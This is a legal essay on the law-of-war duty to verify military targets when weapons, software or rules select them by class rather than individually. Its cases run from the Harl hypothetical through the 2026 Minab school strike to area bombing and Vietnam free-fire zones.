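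That is possible only if very little can happen, so the ICRC wants a treaty to confine these weapons to objects that are military by nature, to limit the area, duration and scale of their use, and to keep them away from places where civilians or civilian objects are present. It also wants people to supervise them and be able to switch them off. It would ban any that target people, since a fighter can surrender or be wounded within seconds. Its examples resemble Harl's. An enemy submarine's signature is unlikely to be confused with a merchant ship's, but a weapon set to attack utility trucks that soldiers have taken over may well hit similar trucks full of fleeing civilians.

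Sari replies that the users cannot complete the duty at activation, because it concerns a particular object and they do not yet have one. They can define the class, build the profile and set the level of confidence, but somebody must arrange for the rest to happen later. The weapon could send its data back and let a person decide, which is slow. It could make the remaining assessments itself, but most of the lawyers Sari cites think current systems cannot assess civilian harm. Or it could break off the attack whenever it detected anything that required such a judgment, which would be easier to build but would make the weapon much less useful.

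Sari adds in *Target Selection by Machines* (Lieber Institute, 2026), a shorter version of the argument, that the ICRC contradicts itself. In its paper, the ICRC rejects classifying objects as military objectives in advance and insists that attackers keep gathering information during an attack where feasible. Sari argues that if the attack begins at activation, the machine must be doing some of the verifying.

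This objection is weaker than it looks. The ICRC makes an exception to its ban on anticipatory classification, "to some extent", for objects that are military by nature, and those are the only targets it would let these weapons attack. It also asks for human supervision, so a person could do some of the later checking. It lets machines carry out technical tasks, but people must judge whether those tasks are done well enough for the attack to be lawful. On that view, a Harpy may compare signatures only if a person has decided that the comparison can be trusted at the time and place of the attack.

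Sari's more basic point still holds. Before launch, the users can have excellent grounds for believing that anything that triggers the weapon will be a lawful target. But that is a belief about whatever turns up, and the text of Article 57 is about the objectives to be attacked. A defender of the ICRC might answer that if everything that could match the criteria is a lawful target, then whatever does match them is too. That answer is persuasive in an evacuated desert with no civilian radars, but not in the Harl valley in April, where the users know that some matches will be farmers.

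William Boothby, a British authority on weapons law whom Sari cites, goes further in allowing for machine judgment. He reads Article 57(2) as "agnostic" about whether a human or something else takes the precautions. If a weapon determines what to attack and no human was able to ensure compliance beforehand, the weapon itself must make the determinations the law requires. Boothby does not mean that existing weapons can do this. In a 2016 book, he thought autonomous attack decisions were unlikely to be lawful for the foreseeable future, except in unusual places with no civilians. He also holds that if a crewed mission could meet the duty to verify and an autonomous one could not, the force should send the crew.

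Sari agrees with Boothby that the text does not require people to do every task, and accepts that a force could in some circumstances delegate all four components to a machine. The machine would have to clear the threshold of doubt, and the military benefit of relying on it would have to outweigh any likely humanitarian harm. Other things being equal, people must do the checking if they can feasibly do it with more confidence than the machine.

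One objection is that AP I uses the word "doubt", which sounds like a state of mind. Sari answers that a weapon satisfies the presumption of civilian status if it holds its fire below a set level of confidence. That works only if the confidence figure matches how often the program is right. A program may rate a picture as 90 per cent likely to show a launcher because launchers were common in the pictures it was trained on. In Harl, it could give a pipe lorry the same score in April as in February, even though a match in April was far more likely to be wrong. Somebody would have to correct the figure for the local traffic or stop using the weapon until the channels were finished.

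A few scholars conclude that if people must make every legal determination, and cannot make the last one before launch, no weapon that selects its own targets can be lawful. The ICRC and most states do not accept this. The ICRC and Sari might both let an army use a Harpy against radars in an empty desert, but they would differ over using the SPICE-type weapon near a busy road. The ICRC would rule it out because of the civilians, while Sari would ask how well the weapon could check a vehicle after launch and whether a person could feasibly do better. Sari has the better reading of Article 57. But as long as the weapon's last check relies on appearance, the ICRC's limits protect civilians more than an assurance that the weapon will check its targets carefully.

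### The UN expert group and the 2026 review conference

States have been discussing similar questions in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. An expert group of its members has been drafting provisions known as the rolling text. The 18 December version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. A weapon can still fit this description if people set the parameters of its targets.

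The version of 5 June 2026, which Sari quotes, added an exception. A weapon falls outside the description if the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack determine "the specific target or group of targets" that it will engage. Determining a set of *potential* targets, or their characteristics, is not enough.

If the commander in Harl sends a weapon against four launchers that a drone can see in a farmyard, the commander has chosen a specific group of targets. If the order is to attack any launcher that appears in the valley before dark, the commander has chosen only characteristics, and the weapon counts as autonomous. The distinction is between knowing which things the weapon will attack and knowing only what kind of things they will be. Sari thinks the duty to verify depends on this same distinction. The text only modestly supports that reading of Article 57, though, because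 the states were deciding which weapons to discuss, not interpreting AP I.

The June text also required "assessment of legal obligations by a human". This could mean that a person must answer for the assessment or must carry out all of it. In the Lieber Institute piece, Sari argues that only the first reading is tenable, because the second would make every weapon covered by the text unlawful.

The June wording of the exception was not final. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists new suggestions from the chair on that paragraph dated 31 August, the first day of the last session. One delegation, in a UN transcript, thought it might be more precise to write "specific group of targets", which would make it harder to pass off a whole class as a group. Another, in a separate UN transcript, opposed adding a reference to the moment of engagement because, in its view, who had determined the target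 mattered more than when the weapon carried that choice out. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, according to the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting that month.

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) objected that the draft report had dropped a limit in earlier versions of the rolling text, which restricted these weapons to objects that are military by nature. Without that limit, the draft left room for criteria based on use, which could cover a bus that carries soldiers in the morning and schoolchildren in the afternoon. According to the UN transcript, Austria welcomed the agreed report as a basis for negotiations but complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone. In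 another UN transcript, Türkiye had put on record its understanding that the references to control and human judgment created no new legal standards.

The review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Jurist, a legal news service, reports that the CCW works by consensus among its 128 parties and that the United States and Russia were among those opposed. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The conference gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to work out an instrument, and states will decide whether to make it binding only after it is drafted.

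## Who counts as planning or deciding upon an attack

The duty to verify falls on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". In Harl, a headquarters adopts the rule about rocket lorries in January, and a drone crew fires under it in April. Whether both owe the duty depends on how far down the ranks that phrase applies and on what counts as one attack.

### The argument over rank

At the conference that negotiated AP I between 1974 and 1977, states argued about which ranks the obligations should cover. According to Sari, Switzerland thought they could concern only "the higher grades of the military hierarchy", and Austria thought that only a higher level of command could take the precautions. A lieutenant under fire, for example, has no reconnaissance aircraft to send. Switzerland feared that the wording would burden junior officers with their seniors' responsibilities.

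When Switzerland signed AP I, and again when it ratified it in 1982, it entered a reservation that Article 57(2) bound only commanders at battalion or group level and above. Austria asked only that a commander's decision be judged on the information actually available at the time, and its declaration did not mention rank.

The Swiss reading would have suited criteria-level approval well. If only senior commanders must take precautions, they can do so by writing a good rule, and the crews who apply it don't have to take any themselves, though they still may not attack civilians.

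According to the ICRC's 1987 commentary, a very large majority of delegations intended one provision to cover every situation, including close combat, where junior officers may have to decide. The ICRC told the conference that it had proposed flexible wording so that each state could adapt the rule to how its forces were organised. Afghanistan regretted that commanders in the field would get so little specific guidance.

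Switzerland withdrew its reservation in June 2005. Its entry in the Dutch government's *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, a register of statements that states have attached to the treaty, now contains only its acceptance of an international fact-finding commission.

Unlike the old Swiss manual, the British manual extends responsibility for precautions from commanders-in-chief and their planning staff down to "single soldiers opening fire on their own initiative". The test is whether a person has any discretion in how the attack is carried out. Sari considers this the dominant view in state practice. The declarations that Britain, Australia and Canada made on joining AP I support the same view, since they refer to commanders "and others" who plan, decide upon or execute attacks.

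Under the discretion test, approving a rule instead of a target pushes the duty down to the people who apply the rule. A gunner who receives the coordinates of the dairy and an order to fire at two o'clock has almost no discretion, but a drone crew with orders to attack any lorry that matches the rule has plenty, because the crew choose which lorry to attack and when. The people who wrote the rule may also keep some of the duty, depending on whether they planned an attack at all.

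### One strike or a whole campaign

Article 49 of AP I defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", including those a force commits while defending itself, without specifying their size. A missile strike on a lorry is an act of violence, and a month of such strikes could loosely count as a single act too.

If each strike is a separate attack, the headquarters staff can argue that they planned no attack in January, because they had no particular lorry, road or date in mind and only told other people how to plan attacks. This reading fits the rest of the treaty well, since whether something is a military objective depends on circumstances that differ from one lorry to the next.

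The International Criminal Court (ICC) gave the strike reading some indirect support in its 2019 trial judgment on Bosco Ntaganda, a Congolese rebel commander. According to Sari, the court took "directing" an attack to mean "selecting the intended target and deciding on the attack". That sounds more like choosing a particular lorry to strike than approving lorries as a category of target. But the court was defining part of a crime, and Article 57 also covers people who plan attacks, so a staff officer could fall outside the ICC's definition and still have the duty to verify.

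On the campaign reading, the attack is the whole operation against rocket lorries, and the people who wrote the rule are plainly among its planners. Ten parties to AP I have made declarations that give this reading some support. Britain's declaration, recorded in the Dutch government register, defines military advantage as the advantage expected from "the attack considered as a whole", not only from parts of it. An attack with parts must be able to include more than one missile. However, the declarations concern only military advantage, and they do not suggest that a force may verify its targets in bulk. They also do not specify how large an attack can be. Four missiles fired at four launchers in one farmyard are easy to regard as a single attack, but forty strikes on different roads over a month are not.

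The campaign reading also makes the assessment too general to be much use. From February to April, the Harl crews picked out 27 launchers and 14 pipe lorries, so about 66 per cent of their matches were right. That would pass Norway's more-likely-than-not test, but February's accuracy does not protect a farmer driving through the valley in April, when only half the matches were right.

Autonomous weapons make the disagreement harder to avoid. The ICRC treats each strike by such a weapon as its own attack but dates all of them from the moment the user activates the weapon. Other writers whom Sari cites put the start elsewhere. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac list three possible moments:

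- when the weapon is activated and begins comparing what it senses with its target profiles
- when it identifies something as a potential target
- when it selects that target for the use of force

Diego Mauri argues that a weapon attacks only when it releases force against a selected target. Jonathan Kwik thinks that much of the dispute over whether autonomy is lawful stems from different ideas of what an attack is. In his view, if every firing is a separate attack, autonomous weapons are essentially ruled out.

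That last conclusion follows only if a planner has to know the particular target in advance, and the word "plan" doesn't require this. The most sensible reading treats each strike as an attack but accepts that people can plan part of it months ahead. Whoever settles in January what crews will fire at in April has helped to plan each of those strikes. Marco Sassòli, a Swiss scholar whom Sari quotes, similarly says that people planning an attack by a robot may be far away in time and place if they define the parameters for the attack and make sure the robot has the information to apply them. The equally authentic French text of Article 57 uses "préparent" ("prepare"), which is if anything a looser word than "plan".

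On this view, the people who write the Harl rule must do whatever verification is feasible in January, mainly checking that the features pick out launchers, and the people who apply the rule must do the rest. The writers cannot treat the matter as finished when they issue the rule. As the Lieber Institute piece notes, the ICRC itself insists that instructions given in advance are not enough precaution on their own.

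Article 57(1) may still apply to someone who did not plan an attack, even on this broad reading of "plan". It requires constant care for civilians in "military operations", a term that covers more than attacks. The United States avoids that wording, so the meaning of "plan" matters more for American staff.

### Five people and one lorry

Suppose the army in Harl has added a program that nominates lorries as targets from drone video. On 9 April, a missile destroys a lorry that turns out to be carrying irrigation pipe. Five people contributed to the strike.

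| Person | What they knew | What they could decide |
|---|---|---|
| The official who approved rockets and missiles as a target set in November | The aims of the war and the name of the class | Whether to approve the set, and on what conditions |
| The lawyer who cleared the rule in January | The intelligence file on launchers, which did not mention irrigation | Whether to advise for it, against it or for changes |
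| The engineer who set the program's features in January | That the program mistakes one pipe lorry in ten for a launcher | Which features count, and how close a match must be |
| The analyst who confirmed the nomination | A short video clip, and that pipe lorries had filled the road all week | Whether to confirm, reject or ask for another look |
| The commander who ordered the strike | That the program had nominated the lorry and the analyst had confirmed it, and what stood near the road | Whether, when and how to strike |

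On any reading of the phrase, the commander decided upon the attack, so the whole duty to verify applies to the commander, including the parts that other people carried out. Sari describes command approval as the point at which command assumes responsibility for the earlier verification. The declarations on available information protect commanders from being judged in hindsight, but Belgium's also covers information the commander could feasibly have obtained. A commander who could have learned the engineer's error rate by phoning, but never asked, has a poor excuse for not knowing it.

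The analyst gave no orders, but rejecting the nomination would probably have saved the farmer. That is enough discretion to give the analyst a share of the duty, which here meant asking for another look if the drone had time for one. If the unit expects analysts to confirm a nomination every few seconds, they have very little discretion, and more of the responsibility belongs to whoever set that pace.

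The engineer is the hardest person to classify. An engineer who wrote a general vehicle-recognition program years ago and sold it to a dozen armies has not planned any of their attacks. The more relevant duty in that case is the state's duty under Article 36 of AP I to review new weapons, means and methods of warfare. But the engineer in Harl tuned the features for this valley and this enemy. That work did more to determine which lorries the army would hit than anything the official or the lawyer did, so it should probably count as planning. The engineer would then plausibly have a duty to test the features against the vehicles that use the valley, and to tell the commander how the results change with the traffic.

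The lawyer gave advice and a commander adopted the rule, so formally the lawyer was neither a planner nor a decision-maker. But a lawyer who insists on a second sighting affects every later strike under the rule, and the British manual's reference to planning staff is broad enough to include that lawyer. The more cautious view is that the duty to verify stays with the commander who adopted the rule, and that the lawyer's job is to give competent advice, which here would have included asking what else on the roads looks like a launcher.

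Although the official had the most power over the war, they had the least over what happened to this lorry. Approving a target set is not an order to attack, and the official had no say in how any strike was carried out. The duty of constant care applies at that level, but a duty to verify particular lorries can hardly apply there. The official might count as having planned or decided upon the attack if they had set the conditions for firing, for instance by directing that a single sighting was enough.

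### Whether anyone holds the whole duty

One objection to spreading the duty over five people is that each could claim to have done everything feasible with the information they had. The engineer knew the error rate and the analyst knew about the traffic, but nobody combined the two facts to work out that the program's match had only an even chance of being right. The more people share a duty, the easier it is for each to assume that somebody else has dealt with it.

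The duties are cumulative. Nothing in Article 57 allows one person's precautions to discharge another's, and the person who decides upon the attack is responsible for all of them, including making sure that one person receives all the relevant facts. The committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia held that a commander must set up an effective system for gathering intelligence. A system is not effective if the person ordering the strike never learns the error rate.

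This reply is good as long as somebody orders each strike. If crews fire on their own authority under the rule, they make the last decision, and the commander who adopted the rule has to make sure they know what the engineer knows. If a weapon selects its own targets, whoever activated it made the last decision. The duty remains in both cases, but the person with the most complete responsibility may never see the lorry.

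Article 57(2)(b) of AP I also imposes a separate duty to cancel or suspend an attack once a mistake about the target, or excessive civilian harm, becomes apparent. Sari reports that, according to the commentary on the 1973 draft, the drafters treated those who launch an attack separately from those who plan it because earlier observations may be partly wrong and circumstances may have changed profoundly since. The final wording does not specify who holds this duty, so it most naturally covers anyone who can still stop the missile. If a member of the drone crew sees pipe sliding out from under the tarpaulin, the crew must break off the attack, regardless of who approved the rule.

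This backstop works only if the mistake becomes apparent to someone in time. On 9 April the lorry looked like a launcher until the missile hit it. And no one can call off a weapon that is out of contact. The Harpy's automatic abort is no substitute for noticing a mistake, because it would also spare an enemy radar that had been switched off to avoid attack.

After the strike, the wreckage shows that the lorry was carrying pipe, not a launcher. On the strike reading, that attack is over and there is nothing left to cancel. On the campaign reading, the attack is still going on and an error has become apparent, so the commander may have to suspend the rule itself. Here, unusually, the campaign reading is better for civilians. But the strike reading should have much the same result, because whoever attacks the next lorry has to verify it knowing that the last one was wrongly confirmed as a launcher.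 Until someone has found out why the program and the analyst both got it wrong, a match under the rule is weak evidence, and a commander who lets the crews keep relying on it alone is not doing everything feasible to verify targets.

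## Whole classes of objects cleared as military objectives

Rocket launchers are easy to approve as a class because they are weapons. Air forces have also wanted bridges, television stations, power plants and oil tankers cleared as classes, and those are much harder to approve. Twice in the 20th century, lawyers tried to settle the matter by listing what an air force may bomb.

### The lists of 1923 and 1956

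In the winter of 1922–23, a commission of jurists from six countries met at The Hague and drafted rules for air warfare, which never became a treaty. Article 24 permitted bombing only where it would bring a distinct military advantage, and only against the objectives it listed. These were military forces, works, establishments and depots, important and well-known arms factories, and lines of communication or transport "used for military purposes".

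The list would have saved commanders less work than it seems to, because it included railways only if they had a military use. A pilot can recognise a railway from the air, but somebody still had to find out what the trains were carrying.

The ICRC tried again in its draft rules of 1956, with a longer annex that included war ministries, airfields, fuel stores, broadcasting stations and plants producing electricity mainly for military consumption. It expected the list to become outdated and wanted experts to review it at least every ten years. An object on the list was still not a military objective if destroying it offered no military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". Governments did not take up the draft, largely because it would also have restricted nuclear weapons.

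The negotiators of AP I kept that phrase and left out the list. A list can be too narrow, as one written in 1923 could not have included radar, which did not exist yet. It can also be too broad, since an entry for broadcasting stations seems to cover a station that plays dance music. An attacker could also treat everything on the list as permanently cleared. A general test avoids these problems but leaves each force to classify objects itself, which is partly why NATO and others still draw up target sets.

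Kalshoven's warning against relying exclusively on abstract categories is based on the same phrase. A bridge might carry tanks to the front in May but commuters in July, after the front has moved a hundred miles. It would still be a bridge on a main road, but bombing it then would probably gain the attacker nothing.

### Nature, location, purpose and use

AP I lists four grounds on which an object can contribute to military action. Legal clearance for a whole class of objects stays valid much longer on some of these grounds than on others.

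| Ground | Example | What can change | What someone must still find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nature | A warship | Very little, short of capture, wreck or retirement | Whether this ship is still in enemy service |
| Location | A mountain pass | The front moves | Whether holding or blocking the pass matters now |
| Purpose | A ferry that the enemy plans to use for troops | The enemy changes its plans | Whether the evidence of the plan is current |
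| Use | A school where soldiers sleep | The soldiers leave | Whether they are there today |

Clearance by class is safest for warships, because the exceptions are few and an attacker can list most of them beforehand. One is HMS Belfast, a cruiser moored on the Thames that still has its guns but is now a museum. Nearly all schools, however, are civilian nearly all the time, so a rule for attacking "schools used as barracks" leaves almost all the work of identifying targets to whoever applies it. Software that nominates buildings, as Habsora reportedly does, often has to deal with targets like these, whose status depends on how they are used.

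The ICRC would allow autonomous weapons to be used only against targets whose legal classification is likely to stay the same between activation and strike. This would exclude objects that are military by purpose or use, because their status depends on "nuanced, context-dependent cues" that a general target profile handles badly. According to the ICRC, this is close to existing practice, since armed forces typically use such weapons only against missiles, radars, warships and similar targets.

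The test is a good one for people as well as machines, but "nature" is a less clear-cut category than it looks. A missile is military because of how it is built. An office block on a naval base is usually put in the same category, but it may look like any other office block and is military because the navy occupies it. If the navy moves out and the base boundary is redrawn to exclude the building, it becomes civilian even though its structure is unchanged.

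### Television in Belgrade

Early on 23 April 1999, during the Kosovo campaign, NATO bombed the headquarters of Serbia's state broadcaster, RTS, and killed between ten and seventeen people. The committee that reviewed the campaign for the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia tribunal (ICTY) considered two justifications for the attack. NATO said the station was part of the network through which Belgrade commanded its forces, and also complained that RTS broadcast propaganda.

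The committee accepted the attack as lawful insofar as it targeted military communications. It doubted that propaganda alone would justify an attack, because lowering public morale may be neither an effective contribution to military action nor a definite military advantage. It also did not consider the media as such a traditional category of target. So an adviser could clear "relay stations that carry military traffic" as a class but not "state television", even if the same mast fell into both classes.

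RTS was back on the air within hours, which makes the advantage look small. The committee answered that the bombing was part of an integrated attack on transmission towers and control buildings across the whole network. This is a version of the campaign reading of "attack", and it helps a force that approves targets by class, because each building's value can then depend partly on the others. But it does not prove that any one building was carrying military traffic.

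The committee advised the prosecutor not to open an investigation. That advice carries less weight than a judgment. The committee generally assumed that NATO's press statements were reliable, and no court tested them.

### Power stations in three wars

NATO also attacked Serbia's electricity supply in 1999, at first with bombs that scattered graphite filaments to short-circuit the grid. Michael Short, the American general in charge of the air campaign, talked publicly of Serbs waking up without power and asking their president what the war was for. As a claim of military advantage, making civilians question the war has the same weakness as the propaganda argument, but cutting power to air defences and headquarters does not. The power strikes were not among the five incidents the committee examined in detail.

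A commission that settled claims between Eritrea and Ethiopia came closer to clearing power stations as a class. Ethiopia had bombed Eritrea's new Hirgigo power station in May 2000, before it was in full operation. In 2005 the commission held that power stations are usually important enough to a state's wartime communications, transport and industry to be military objectives. It made an exception for stations that are cut off from the general grid and supply only hospitals or other uses with no bearing on the war. A majority of the commission found the attack on Hirgigo lawful, with its president dissenting.

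That comes close to a presumption in favour of attack, with individual assessment reduced to looking for exceptions. It is defensible for connected grids, where the same lines supply both barracks and hospitals. But if most of a grid can be a military objective, the protection of the people who depend on it has to come mainly from proportionality. No one can judge proportionality for power stations in general, because the harm to civilians depends on what each facility supplies at the time of the attack, and a substation that supplies a rail depot in June may be needed to heat a city in January.

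The ICC's warrants over Ukraine follow that logic. In 2024 its judges issued warrants for four senior Russian officers and officials, including Sergei Shoigu, the former defence minister, and Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the general staff. The warrants concern missile strikes on power plants and substations between October 2022 and March 2023. Russia says such strikes hit facilities serving Ukraine's military industry.

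The judges found reasonable grounds to believe that the strikes were directed at civilian objects. For any installations that did qualify as military objectives, they found reasonable grounds to believe that the expected civilian harm was clearly excessive. They therefore did not need to rule that power stations as a class are civilian. "Reasonable grounds to believe" is a much lower standard than a conviction requires. Still, the finding on excessive harm means that a commander with a sound legal opinion that the class is a military objective could be charged over the strikes.

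### Oil, drugs and "war-sustaining" objects

The widest class in regular use is the American one, which covers objects that contribute to an opponent's "war-fighting or war-sustaining capability". The US Military Commissions Act of 2009 uses this wording, and the Pentagon's Law of War Manual takes the same approach. AP I instead requires an effective contribution to *military action*. The traditional example of a war-sustaining object is Confederate cotton, which Union forces destroyed in the American Civil War because its export paid for weapons.

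Yoram Dinstein, an Israeli authority on the law of war, objects that the connection between exports and military action is too remote. The *San Remo Manual* of 1994, a restatement of the law of naval warfare, considered the American wording and left it out. Ryan Goodman, an American law professor, argued in 2016 that targeting such objects has more support in law and practice than critics acknowledge.

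The argument had practical consequences in Syria in November 2015, when American aircraft destroyed 116 tanker lorries near Abu Kamal that were carrying oil from fields held by Islamic State. Some of that oil fuelled the group's own vehicles, and a tanker supplying them is a military objective under any definition. But the group also sold crude to private dealers, and a dealer's tanker on its way to a village market had at most already contributed some money to the group. The two kinds of tanker look identical from the air. The coalition treated the drivers as civilians and dropped leaflets about 45 minutes before the strike, telling them to get out and run. It had therefore approved the lorries as a class without approving the people in them. This was sensible, but it also acknowledged that many of the drivers were ordinary traders.

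In Afghanistan, US forces bombed what they said were Taliban drug laboratories. After strikes on more than 60 sites in Farah and Nimroz provinces on 5 May 2019, the UN mission verified 39 civilian casualties, including 30 deaths. It concluded that drug facilities and the people working in them were not lawful targets merely because they contributed economically or financially to a party's war effort. The American command disputed the mission's casualty findings and legal conclusion, and maintained that the people in the laboratories were Taliban combatants.

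Individual assessment looks easy when a class is defined by its war-sustaining role. If revenue is enough to make an object a target, every tanker leaving the oilfield qualifies, and the attacking crew need not ask where the oil is going. The crew make fewer mistakes only because the definition includes the doubtful cases. The critics have the stronger reading of the treaty, since "military action" is a strange way to describe selling oil. The United States is not bound by that text and claims support in customary law, but it needs more states to agree openly, and few have.

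### A thousand targets in a day

The US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, raised a different problem, that of keeping the records behind large classes up to date. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with help from the Maven Smart System, and 13,000 within a month. The commentary *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), citing Reuters, puts the American total at 13,500 strikes, almost all supported by Maven.

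"Supported" could mean anything from displaying a map to proposing the target. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Anthropic's language model Claude was built into Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that Claude does not directly create targets but helps intelligence officers identify points of interest. The published figures therefore don't show how many of the targets a program first suggested.

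### The school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, was among the places hit on the first day. Several facts about it do not depend on anonymous officials. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that the school stood less than 100 yards from an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base and had once been inside the base's perimeter. Satellite images examined by The New York Times show that a fence was built between the two sometime between 2013 and 2016. Three public entrances were opened, the watchtowers near the building were removed, and a sports field was painted on the asphalt. The school also had a public website.

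A verified video shows a Tomahawk missile hitting the base next door that day, and the United States is the only party to the war that uses Tomahawks. Counts of the dead range from about 155 to more than 175, and most of the dead were children.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), carrying a Washington Post report, noted that the school may still have had some affiliation with the Guards' navy. That would not make it a military objective, because a school for sailors' children is still a civilian object.

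What happened inside the American targeting system is known only from press reports, most of them based on unnamed sources:

- **The record.** The New York Times reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency's data still labelled the building as military, and that officers at Central Command, the headquarters running the war, used the data to set the missile's coordinates. These were preliminary findings of a military investigation.
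- **The missed correction.** An analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed and recorded it in a system with no link to the main targeting database. This comes from a Bloomberg investigation that Kalinin (2026), in *Провал разведки и технологий*, summarises for a Ukrainian news site.
- **The warnings.** Three sources told CNN that officials had bypassed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence before the strike, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).
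- **The staff.** Kalinin also relays that the Pentagon had cut its teams for reducing civilian harm by about 90 per cent. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, and nobody from it checked the site.

The Pentagon has not released the findings of its investigation into the Iran school strike. Members of Congress demanded them on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) relayed that officials intended to withhold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November. O'Connor wrote on 26 November that the findings were still unpublished.

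If the press accounts are right, the class itself was properly approved. Buildings on an enemy naval base are about as safe a category as a legal adviser will be asked to approve. The mistake was counting this building as a member of the class, because it had stopped belonging some ten years earlier and the record had not been updated.

The building hit at Minab, though, was in form approved as an individual target rather than under a criterion, with its own entry and coordinates. In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Tim Kaine refers to "preselected lists" prepared before the war and complains that the school "continued to be revalidated" as a military target (Kaine 2026). People apparently reviewed the entry more than once, but they seem to have checked it against the database it came from. If one record in two hundred were out of date, a first day of a thousand targets would include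 five wrong buildings, and reviewing all thousand against the same records would catch none of them.

It is unclear how much the software mattered. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. By Kalinin's account, some Central Command staff had expected Maven to detect stale or contradictory intelligence by itself, while Palantir, which makes Maven, answered that it is not responsible for the source data and that nothing shows its software caused the strike. These accounts can all be true, because a program can work as designed and still lead someone to skip a check. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) argues on similar grounds that the duty to verify covers the reliability of both the system and the intelligence.

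Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) concluded within two weeks that the United States had broken the law by failing to take all feasible precautions. That was early, given that it relied on leaked preliminary findings, but the argument is strong. The Völkerrechtsblog article points out that journalists identified the school from open sources, so the target could plainly have been checked again. The New York Times observed that information sometimes goes unverified in the fast-moving first days of a war. That might excuse a failure to verify a lorry that has just appeared, but it is a poor excuse for a building on a list that was ready before the war, when the attacker also chose the day the war would start.

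None of the reports establishes whether a lawyer reviewed the entry for the building, only the list, or only the category of naval facilities. The file would have described a naval building, so a lawyer who read it could have applied the law correctly and still approved the strike, unless the file gave the date of the imagery and the lawyer asked about it. Minab is therefore not evidence that lawyers approved too broad a rule, or that having a lawyer review every target would have saved the school.

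The nearest precedent is the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, during the Kosovo campaign, which killed three people. The CIA had used outdated maps and mistaken the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, and military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. The ICTY committee thought that neither the aircrew nor senior leaders should be held criminally responsible, because another agency had given them wrong information. Human Rights Watch also accepts that an act is a war crime only if someone acted deliberately or recklessly. But the leaders in 1999 apparently had no reason to distrust the address, whereas some of those responsible for the Iran lists had been told repeatedly that the intelligence was years old, if CNN's sources are right.

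## Free-fire zones, area bombing and lists of persons

At Minab the class of target was sound, but a school was wrongly counted in it. Other criteria were themselves faulty, because they replaced individual assessment with something easier to establish, such as where people were, whether their names were on a list, or what they had once done.

### Cities as targets

On 14 February 1942 a directive from Britain's Air Ministry, quoted in *Area bombing*, made "the morale of the enemy civil population", especially that of industrial workers, the new primary objective of the RAF's bombers. According to World War Two Daily's *Saturday 14 February 1942* (2019), the directive also authorised Bomber Command to use its forces "without restriction", and instructions the next day clarified that crews were to aim at built-up areas. Charles Portal, the head of the RAF, had wanted it to be clear that the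 aiming points were not dockyards or aircraft factories.

The main reason was that crews could not find anything smaller than a city. A 1941 study of bombing photographs had found that only about one in three of the crews who reported attacking their target had come within five miles of it. An average crew could reliably find a city at night, so the Air Ministry had resolved the features question by making cities the class of target. The army in Harl would have done the same if it had decided to attack all lorries because it could not tell launchers from pipe lorries.

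The first big success under the directive was the raid on Lübeck on the night of 28 March 1942. According to the Canadian official history, Arthur Harris, the new head of Bomber Command, chose the town because it was fairly easy to find, poorly defended and full of old timbered houses. The directive had listed Lübeck only as an alternative industrial objective. The 234 aircraft carried 144 tons of incendiaries, and the raid killed about 300 people.

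For occupied countries such as France, the RAF had quite different rules. Crews could bomb only military objectives, had to be able to identify them, and had to hold off if an error would put a populated area at serious risk. The RAF could therefore write rules that required individual assessment, but it did not apply them to German cities such as Lübeck.

Ministers defended the campaign as an attack on German industry. Britain had few other ways of striking Germany at the time, and German bombers had already burned British cities. The historian Tami Biddle, interviewed in *Morality of British area bombing*, points out that the RAF had already attacked Mannheim as a city in December 1940, before the directive. But before the war the British government would have considered such a directive illegal. In 1944 George Bell, the Bishop of Chichester, told the House of Lords that it was wrong to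 obliterate a whole town because parts of it contained military and industrial sites. Estimates of the German civilians killed by all Allied bombing range from about 350,000 to 600,000.

### Free-fire zones in Vietnam

In South Vietnam, American forces that wanted to shell or bomb near a populated place normally needed clearance from a South Vietnamese official, usually the province chief. For a free-fire zone, the South Vietnamese authorities gave approval once, on the understanding that the zone held no friendly troops or civilians, and the Americans could then fire into it without asking again. Aircraft usually dropped leaflets or broadcast warnings beforehand, and troops sometimes moved the inhabitants out. In late 1965 the American command renamed these areas "specified strike zones", because the old name suggested that anything was allowed.

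Officials argued that a free-fire zone only determined whose permission gunners needed before firing. American directives still required troops to minimise civilian casualties, but in practice many units presumed that anyone who had stayed in a zone was an enemy.

In January 1967, US troops emptied and demolished the village of Ben Suc, north-west of Saigon, and moved about 6,000 people out of the surrounding area. Bernard Rogers, an American general who took part, later described flying over the area two days after the operation ended and seeing many people who appeared to be Viet Cong, the communist insurgents, on bicycles or on foot. Guerrillas look much like farmers from a helicopter, and the main reason for thinking these people were guerrillas was that civilians were supposed to have left.

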